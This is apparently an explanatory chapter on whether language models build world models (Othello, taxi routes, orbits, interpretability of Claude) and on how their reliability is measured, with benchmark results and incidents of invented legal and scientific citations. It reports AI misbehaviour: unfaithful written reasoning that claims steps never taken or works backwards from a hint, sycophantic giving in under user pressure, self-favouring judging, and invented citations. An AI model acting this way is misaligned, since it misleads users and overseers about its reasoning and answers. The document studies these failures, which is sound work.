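In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran this test with Othello, a game in which a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. They trained a small model to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed the squares played in each game but did not include the rules, the colours of the discs or the layout of the board.

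The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a model retrained without the games that opened on square C5, a quarter of all possible games, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's internal state. The best probe was wrong on about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model with random weights. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time, so a probe can extract considerable information about the board even from a model that has learned nothing.

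To intervene, Li and colleagues chose one square and adjusted the model's internal numbers until the probe's output for that square changed. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers also use numbers from earlier in the game that still reflect the old board. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

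| Altered boards | Average errors without the adjustment | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The second row is especially good evidence, because no game in the training data could have led to those boards.

Only a nonlinear probe could read the board well. Simpler linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that this was because the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A disc's label therefore switches every turn, so a linear probe for "black" fails. When the probe's labels are also based on whose turn it is, a linear probe can read the board easily, and simple vector arithmetic on the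 internal state is enough to control the model's moves.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned similar features of the board, which could be matched to the real board with up to 99% accuracy. The finding is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model design, although this match does not show that the models use those features.

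### The steps from Dallas to Austin

Othello has exact rules and only 60 possible moves. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the Anthropic study that also examined features for familiar names, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) intervened on a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It might have gone from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or memorised a direct link between the two cities.

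Their tracing method found signs of both. They tested the two-step explanation by changing groups of features:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Turn down the "Dallas" features | The "Texas" features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Turn down the features that promote naming a capital | The model names something other than a capital |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

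The California features came from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Sacramento is the answer the two-step explanation predicts, so the state was a real step in the computation. The direct link from Dallas to Austin was too weak to keep the original answer once the state changed.

This experiment shows what caused the model's answer, but not whether the model has any knowledge of causes in the world, because a state does not cause its capital the way a disease causes a symptom. A medical example from the same study comes closer to testing that. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, mildly raised liver enzymes and a blood pressure of 162/98. The question was which other symptom to check for, and the model answered visual disturbances.

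Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy, were active even though the prompt did not contain the word. When Lindsey and colleagues turned these features down, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead. That symptom fits disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, and features for those disorders had also been active from the start.

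The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successes. These examples show that a language model can use intermediate steps of this kind, but not how often it does.

### Good directions from a faulty map

A model can also do well without a coherent record of the world it describes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on directions through Manhattan, based on real taxi journeys. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes calculated with varied street lengths, and a third from random walks.

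The models' routes between new pairs of places were valid 96% to 99% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Probes could read the current intersection from the models' internal states in more than 90% of cases.

These measures can miss serious faults. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full, yet it keeps no record of the board. A better test has to check several steps ahead.

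They used two such tests. The compression score measures whether a model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, when the destination is also the same. The distinction score measures the share of continuations possible from one place but not another that the model accepts only from the correct place. A perfect score on either test is 1. The researchers also introduced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random valid ones.

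| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, varied street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would put at least one detour in roughly a third of journeys. The share of valid routes fell by about as much, which suggests that the model trained on shortest routes rarely recovered from a single detour.

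The random-walk model shows how much the training data matter. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so a model trained on them never learns how to continue after one. The random-walk model was also larger than the shortest-route model and had about 30 times as many examples. But the model trained on varied street lengths was just as large and also had many more examples, and it handled detours no better than the shortest-route model, so the random-walk model probably did better because its routes were more varied. The same researchers found a similar contrast in Othello, where a model trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced it into unusual moves, while one trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly.

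Even so, the random-walk model did not have a correct map. The map that researchers reconstructed from its routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips do not explain the model's faulty map. A system can therefore pass a demanding practical test without having a coherent model of its subject.

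### Accurate orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The ellipse is enough to predict where a planet will go next, but the force law also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained only to predict orbits would learn the force law too.

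Researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means an exact match. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet and tested how it generalized to new cases. A model that had learned Newton's law should have needed few examples, but this model's force predictions were poor.

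A program that searches for formulas found a different one in the model's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. Such a search returns a formula for any set of numbers, so the odd formulas are not evidence that the model stores those laws. They do show that its predictions followed no single law.

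Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the other times. Most of the results were poor. This is weak evidence about what such models know, because the test covered only five solar systems and the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models had to recognise the problem before they could apply the law.

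In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the specialised model failed because of its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and the model began training with no information that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Even after 20 billion tokens of training, its internal map of space was badly distorted at small scales. In smaller experiments, dividing each coordinate into fewer tokens helped most. More data also helped, with diminishing returns, while larger internal vectors made little difference, which suggests that scale alone would be an inefficient remedy.

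Liu and colleagues then gave models the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training to stop errors building up, and varied how many past positions the models could use:

| Past positions available | How well a probe could read the force (R²) | How well a probe could read the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The equation of motion helps to explain the difference. For a short time step Δt,

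r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A model limited to two positions has little to fit an ellipse to, so the natural way to predict the next position is to work out the acceleration, which gravity determines. With 100 positions, fitting an ellipse is easier and less sensitive to noise. The models with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, although the force was harder to read from them.

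This answers the claim that such models can't represent forces at all, but it leaves several questions open. Liu and colleagues used probes but did not alter the internal states to test whether the predictions would change accordingly. Every orbit had the same central mass, so the models could not learn how force depends on mass. The designers limited the history to two positions because they already knew the physics, and a scientist looking for an unknown law would not have that knowledge.

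### Many partial rules

The successes and failures both fit an intermediate view, in which a model contains many rules of limited scope. Some rules track the causes in a situation, and others track superficial features of the text. The details of the question determine which rules most influence the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways working in parallel for almost every prompt they examined, and some looked sounder than others. One prompt described a 45-year-old man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The swollen ankles and shortness of breath correctly activated features for heart failure. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, were also active, but they received only weak input from any of the listed symptoms. Asking about chest pain is a good way to tell the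 two conditions apart, but the researchers could not determine whether the model had compared them.

Othello models also seem to have partial knowledge. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained models to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves, so the models had learned enough about the board for the task they were trained on. That knowledge also helped with other tasks. A model first trained to predict moves could tell which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same design without that training. The researchers also cite two 2024 studies that found "bags of heuristics" in an Othello model and in a model that did arithmetic.

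Studdiford and Lupyan distinguished attention heads that respond to content from those that respond to abstract relations by swapping activity between prompts. They recorded one head's activity on an altered version of a question and inserted it while the model processed the original. The same model contained both kinds of head, and the content heads tended to lie in earlier layers. They do not take their results to rule out genuine world models.

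The partial-rules view can explain almost any mix of right and wrong answers after the fact, which is a weakness. To confirm it, researchers would have to identify a rule by intervening on the model as it answers some questions, then predict which other questions it will get wrong when they switch that rule off. For example, switching off the step from city to state should cause more errors on questions about obscure cities than on the one about Dallas, where a direct link could still supply the answer. If the view is right, ordinary errors should also cluster where a superficial rule and a causal one give different answers. If switching off one mechanism harmed every question equally, a single shared model would be a better explanation. If no component had a consistent effect across questions, it would be wrong to call the components rules.

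### Closed weights and written reasoning

Most people who need to judge a product cannot run these experiments, because companies rarely release the weights of their leading models. Access to the weights would not be enough, because the analysis is slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding how the model processes a single prompt takes a few hours of work, even when the prompt has only tens of words. Reasoning models can write thousands of words before they answer, so there is far more to analyze.

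Reading a model's written reasoning is an obvious substitute for examining its internals, but that reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer. Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. It probably learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

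The working a model writes before its answer can also be misleading. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, its internal features included the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one. When the prompt included a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. The missing calculation is a less certain finding than the backwards reasoning, because the method captures only part of the model's processing and could have missed it. These few examples from one model can't show how often written reasoning is unfaithful, but they do show that a tester can't assume it is faithful.

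Written reasoning can still affect a model's answer, because the model predicts the answer partly from the text it has already written. If a service allows it, a tester can edit one step, such as changing "the blood pressure is high" to "the blood pressure is normal", and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the step can influence the answer, though it may not have determined the original one.

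A deployed system also contains more than a model. It may search the web, run code and follow instructions that the user cannot see, and its developer may update any of these features without notice. A wrong answer can come from an outdated web page, and the system may stop giving a correct answer after an update. The results of an outside test therefore describe the whole system on the date of the test.

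### Testing a triage assistant from outside

Suppose a clinic is considering an assistant that reads patients' messages and recommends emergency care, a same-day appointment or a routine one. An outside tester can't alter the assistant's internal state but can alter the messages. Clinicians first list the factors that should affect the recommendation, then write down the correct recommendation for each test message before anyone runs the system.

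One message might come from a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has a headache and a blood pressure of 162/98. The tester changes one detail at a time:

| Change | Expected effect | Possible explanation if the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure becomes 112/70 | Less urgent | The system responds to "pregnant" and "headache" and ignores the reading |
| Different patient name | None | Irrelevant details affect the recommendation |
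| Blood pressure comes first in the message | None | The order of the facts affects it |
| Patient writes 112/70, then corrects it to 162/98 | None | The system keeps using the first reading |

The irrelevant changes need as much thought as the relevant ones. In Studdiford and Lupyan's stories, far fewer people chose the expected answer when stew replaced coffee, a change that was meant to be irrelevant. A change of city could also matter to a doctor if an infection is spreading there, even though it might look irrelevant.

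Tests that change one detail at a time can also miss important combinations. Moderately raised blood pressure, for example, may be routine in most adults but urgent in pregnancy. Six yes-or-no factors give 64 combinations, but a starting message and its six single-factor changes cover only seven. The tester should add at least the combinations that clinicians consider dangerous.

The last two rows of the table are based on the compression test in the taxi study, which needs only a system's outputs. Two conversations that give the same facts in different ways should lead to the same advice. Vafa and colleagues applied a version of this test to GPT-4, whose weights are closed, using seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but its compression score was only 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often gave different answers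 about which further clues were possible.

Next, the tester can check how the assistant handles distribution shift by using messages from another clinic, messages with spelling mistakes or in a patient's second language, and cases where medical guidelines have changed since the model was trained. If the assistant searches for documents, the tester can include an outdated one among the results. The taxi models show why this stage matters, since their 99% success on ordinary journeys did not predict how they would handle detours.

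Every test needs repeating, because the same message can get different answers. Suppose the assistant recommends emergency care in 196 of 200 runs with the original message and in 180 of 200 after a change of name. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.98 × 0.02/200 + 0.90 × 0.10/200) ≈ 2.3 points

so chance is an unlikely explanation. A fall from 196 to 194 would mean very little.

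A system can pass every test and still fail occasionally in use. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 independent tests. Passing all 300 is therefore reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, provided the tester draws the messages at random from those the clinic expects to receive. Running one message 300 times provides that evidence only for that message. The tester should also repeat the whole set after any update to the model, its instructions or its search tool.

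A pass shows that this version of the assistant responded correctly to the listed factors and ignored the irrelevant ones in the cases tested. An assistant without a causal model of disease could also pass if it had a collection of partial rules that happened to cover those cases. A pass may still be good enough for the clinic, as long as its patients resemble the ones in the test.

A repeatable failure supports a firmer conclusion. If the recommendation stays the same when the blood pressure drops from 162/98 to 112/70, the assistant does not reliably use blood pressure, however many other cases it gets right. The model may still have the medical knowledge, because a superficial rule, a hidden instruction or a poor search result could have overridden it. Running the same messages with search switched off would show whether the search results caused the failure.

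## How reliability is measured and how current systems perform

A clinic can test an assistant on its own messages, but most people compare systems by published scores. These scores measure different things, and a model can lead on one and do badly on another.

### Accuracy, error and consistency

Suppose a model faces 100 factual questions. It gets 60 right, answers 5 correctly but too vaguely, gets 15 wrong and declines the other 20. We can describe this one result in several ways:

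| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers ÷ all questions | 60/100 = 60% |
| Hallucination rate | Wrong answers ÷ questions without a correct answer | 15/40 = 38% |
| Error among answers given | Wrong answers ÷ all answers | 15/80 = 19% |
| Net score | Correct minus wrong answers, per 100 questions | 45 |

The hallucination rate in the table, as defined by the AA-Omniscience benchmark, is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Someone reading an answer usually wants to know how often the model is wrong when it answers, which is a different measure. Other benchmarks calculate the hallucination rate as a share of claims or replies.

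A model's hallucination rate can rise even as its share of wrong answers falls. If a better model gets 90 questions right, 6 wrong and declines 4, its hallucination rate is 60%, well above the first model's 38%, even though only 6% of its answers are wrong.

Consistency is whether a model succeeds again when it gets the same question, or a slightly different version of it. Two models can both average 80% on a 100-question test but differ in consistency. Suppose one always gets the same 80 questions right and the other 20 wrong, while the second has an 80% chance of getting each question right on each run. Over four runs, the first model would get 80 questions right every time, and the second only about 41 (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

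### Knowledge and guessing in AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The benchmark covers business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system writes short-answer questions from authoritative sources, and models answer them without web search or other tools. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

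A second language model grades the answers. One question requires the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so the grader marks "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. A correct answer scores 1 point, an incorrect answer scores −1, and partially correct answers and abstentions score 0.

Accuracy on this benchmark mostly measures knowledge, though it does not show whether a model never stored a fact or failed to recall it. The hallucination rate measures guessing. In the current results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference between these figures is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. These wrong answers account for about 57% of the questions it did not get right, although rounding in the published scores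 means the true figure could be from 51% to 63%. Ignoring partial answers, only about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong.

Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes as the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The rate counts wrong answers as a share of the questions Carbon did not get right. If its accuracy is at least 45%, it answered at most 2.3% of all the questions wrongly.

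The next table adds four models from the 2025 launch, which used a different set of questions. Artificial Analysis published accuracy together with either a hallucination rate or a net score, and the other figures are calculated from these. The last column leaves out partial answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
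|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | 45% or more | 4% | 2% or less | 5% or less |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at the launch and declined many questions, but its knowledge was so limited that more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Fable's hallucination rate is more than twice as high, but its answers are far more likely to be right.

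A model can therefore get a low rate by declining the questions it would get wrong, or by declining many questions whether or not it would get them wrong. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate in the current results, at 8%, though it is far smaller than the other leading models. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and in 2025 its net score of 0 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested.

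Whether Fable or Carbon is the better choice depends on how serious an error is. If a wrong answer subtracts L times as much as a correct answer adds, Fable scores 79 − 12L and Carbon scores at least 45 − 2.3L. Fable leads at L = 1, the benchmark's own penalty, but at L = 4 Fable scores 31 and Carbon at least 36. This comparison assumes that the models' answers stay the same when the penalty changes, but Fable might decline to answer more often if the prompt stated the higher penalty.

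Scores have risen a great deal since the launch. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that only three models gave more correct answers than wrong ones, and the best net score was 4.8. That score isn't directly comparable with 67, because the question set has since gone from 6,000 questions to 3,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so an easier test does not explain the rise.

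Some of the gap may come from how Jackson and colleagues built the original test. They tried the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult, which would have lowered the scores of models from that time in particular. Leaked questions are a less likely explanation. When the current version came out in October 2026, 86 models' scores on its private and public questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

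The benchmark also changes the incentives that Kalai and colleagues criticised, because it gives developers who want to rank high on Artificial Analysis' intelligence index a reason to train models to decline to answer. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and the hallucination rate another 5%. Cutting the hallucination rate from 57% to 4% would add about 2.7 points to a model's overall score, as much as a 27-point rise in accuracy.

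### Consistency on easy questions

In AA-Omniscience, models answer each hard question once. In November 2026, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues instead tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, repeating each one (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). In one prompt, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. In another, it must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

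The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Under the strict score, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

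The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on the strict score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on a looser measure that accepts a success within four tries, so they were able to solve the problems but did not do so every time.

That drop is smaller than we would expect if mistakes occurred at random. If every answer had the same independent probability of being right, the probability of 16 correct answers in a row would be that number raised to the power 16. At the other extreme, a model might always fail certain prompts and always pass the rest. If no two of the failed prompts belonged to the same family, each would cause one family of four prompts to fail.

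| Right on a single try | Families passed if errors are independent | Families passed if certain prompts always fail, one per family |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 52% | 84% |
| 97% | 61% | 88% |
| 98% | 72% | 92% |

The real results are much closer to the last column. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got 97.8% right on single tries. If its errors were independent, it would have got about 70% on the strict score, but it got 92.4%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a small number of families. It does not always fail on those families, since the looser score shows that it can get them right.

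This affects how well the result applies to longer tasks. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most multi-step tasks because errors compound. If errors are independent, the model would fail more than half the time once a task has at least 17 steps at 96% accuracy, or 35 at 98%. If errors are concentrated in certain kinds of steps, the number of steps matters less than whether the task includes one of those kinds.

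The scores also understate how well models do on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. Faisal reports that at least three of four people answered each original question correctly, but people's average accuracy was 90.8%, lower than the leading models' single-try scores. A fair comparison of consistency would need people to answer the same 16 questions repeatedly, with enough time between attempts to forget their earlier answers.

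Although only 58% of the prompts included images, errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

None of the three common explanations fits these visual errors well. Counting mugs doesn't depend on a fact the model might lack, and no training document gives the wrong number for a new picture. A reward for guessing could make the model answer when unsure, but the first problem is that it misread the image. The exam also provides very little evidence about causal reasoning, which is the subject of only 2 of the 136 families.

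The ranking also differs from the one on AA-Omniscience. Fable has the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but here it passed 73.7% of families on the strict score, compared with 80.5% for Carbon. Buyers who want a model to recall facts from memory should therefore use a different ranking from those who want to automate the reading of diagrams.

### Which published failures still occur

Most of the experiments on hallucination and reasoning used models that companies have since replaced. To test how much this matters, Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the results and compared the effect's size in September 2026 with its size in the original paper.

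A finding is called "expired" if a fifth or less of the original effect remains. For example, a 2023 study found that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. If the effect is measured as the share of fake citations, that finding expires once the trend falls to 11%. The problem may therefore still occur after the finding expires, and it may remain serious in particular models.

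| Result | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, dropping a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | Failing to recall a fact in reverse, inventing software packages, hallucinating in specialist subjects |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | Giving praise that follows the user's preference, favouring one's own work as a judge, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

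Invented citations have become rare in recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that the leading models invent citations at a rate at or close to zero. This is the best evidence so far that developers can greatly reduce one of the most notorious kinds of guessing. Hallucination in specialist subjects, which depends more on what a model knows, has become less common but still occurs.

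Sycophancy increased in one respect and declined in another. Of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception, six expired and one grew, which was models' tendency to rate something more highly because the user likes it. Models also became less likely to give in when challenged on a factual question.

That improvement may depend on how long the user persists. In *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, Huang (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who kept arguing for up to 25 turns and adapted to each reply. The tests covered four commercial systems and three versions of a small open model. All seven gave in more often as the conversation went on, so a test that stops after one or two challenges would miss much of the effect. Emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with giving in.

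In the cases where Huang could read a model's written reasoning, it often still contained the correct position even though the reply conceded the point, which is evidence against missing knowledge as the cause. Huang also concludes that the model chooses to please the user. This is harder to establish, because models in experiments by Shapira and colleagues switched answers more readily for a credible source than for the user, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

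The retest is limited because widely cited failures are not a random sample. Developers hear about them and have good reason to fix them, and discussions of the test questions can end up in training text. Almost everyone in the field knew the joke about models miscounting the letters in "strawberry", for example. Obscure failures that nobody has written about may last much longer.

Even so, the retest is a good reason to distrust broad conclusions drawn from old models. Turner mentions an April 2026 paper that found doctoral students better than generative AI at certain biology questions. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The comparison may have been sound for that model, but it was already out of date as a claim about AI in general.

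### Court filings, consultants' reports and a ruling in Munich

Court cases are the most visible examples of what happens when people rely on a wrong answer, which benchmarks do not show. Voss reports that, by June 2026, a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one of them, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 for briefs that contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) puts the number of cases with sanctions above 2,000 by October. The two counts may use different criteria, so they do not show how fast the number grew over the summer.

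Consultancies have had similar trouble. In October 2025, according to Voss, Deloitte Australia refunded part of the roughly AU$440,000 price of a government review that contained invented academic references and an invented quotation. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026) described another case, in a report about AI.

In these incidents, the model lacked the relevant knowledge and guessed, and a person then did not look up the reference. A lawyer can check in a few minutes whether a case exists, and doing so would have kept the invented citation from reaching the judge.

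The Munich case concerned a different kind of product, Google's AI Overviews, which appear above its search results and answer the user's query directly. Voss reports that in May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for harmful false statements in them. The court treated the text as Google's "own statement" rather than a search result it merely displayed. A false overview can come from a bad web page, a faulty summary of a good one, or a guess. If the text is the company's own statement, the company cannot avoid responsibility just by pointing to the page. It is not yet clear whether other courts will follow the ruling.

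### Why incident counts are not error rates

The count of court cases rose about eightfold in a year, but that could be because lawyers used AI more often, not because models became less reliable. If lawyers used AI ten times as often, the same rise would mean that each use had become 20% less likely to lead to a reported case. The count also depends on whether lawyers catch the citations that models invent, whether someone else notices the ones they miss, and whether the tracker records those cases.

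Here are two imaginary years, each with a million uses of AI in legal work and every noticed case recorded:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses with an invented citation | 2% | 0.2% |
| Share of these that lawyers miss | 10% | 100% |
| Share of missed cases that someone notices | 50% | 50% |
| Reported cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The count did not change even though the model improved tenfold. The count could also rise while both models and lawyers improved, if judges began to check every citation. Incident counts are still useful for proving that a kind of harm happens, showing who suffers it and setting a minimum for how often it occurs.

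An audit of scientific references comes closer to measuring a rate than a count of complaints does, because it searches a whole body of documents. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes a check of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large repositories. The number of references to nonexistent works rose sharply after language models came into wide use. A conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932 invented references. That would be about 0.13% of all the references in the audit, but a larger share of those from 2025, because the audit also covers earlier papers.

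The invented references were spread thinly over many papers. They were more common in fields that had taken up AI quickly, in papers whose wording showed signs of AI assistance, and among small teams and early-career researchers. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of these references. The undeserved credit went disproportionately to scholars who were already prominent. If later models train on these papers, the invented references will become errors in their training data.

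This is an error rate for published papers, not for models. Nobody knows how many references the researchers asked a model to supply, or how many false ones they deleted before publication. The audit's findings are therefore compatible with those of Queen and Zou. Researchers writing the 2025 papers used older models than the best ones in the retest, and many people use cheaper models than the leading ones. Even if every writer switched to a model that invented references a tenth as often, the number of false references published would rise if writers asked for more than ten times as many references and checked them no more carefully.
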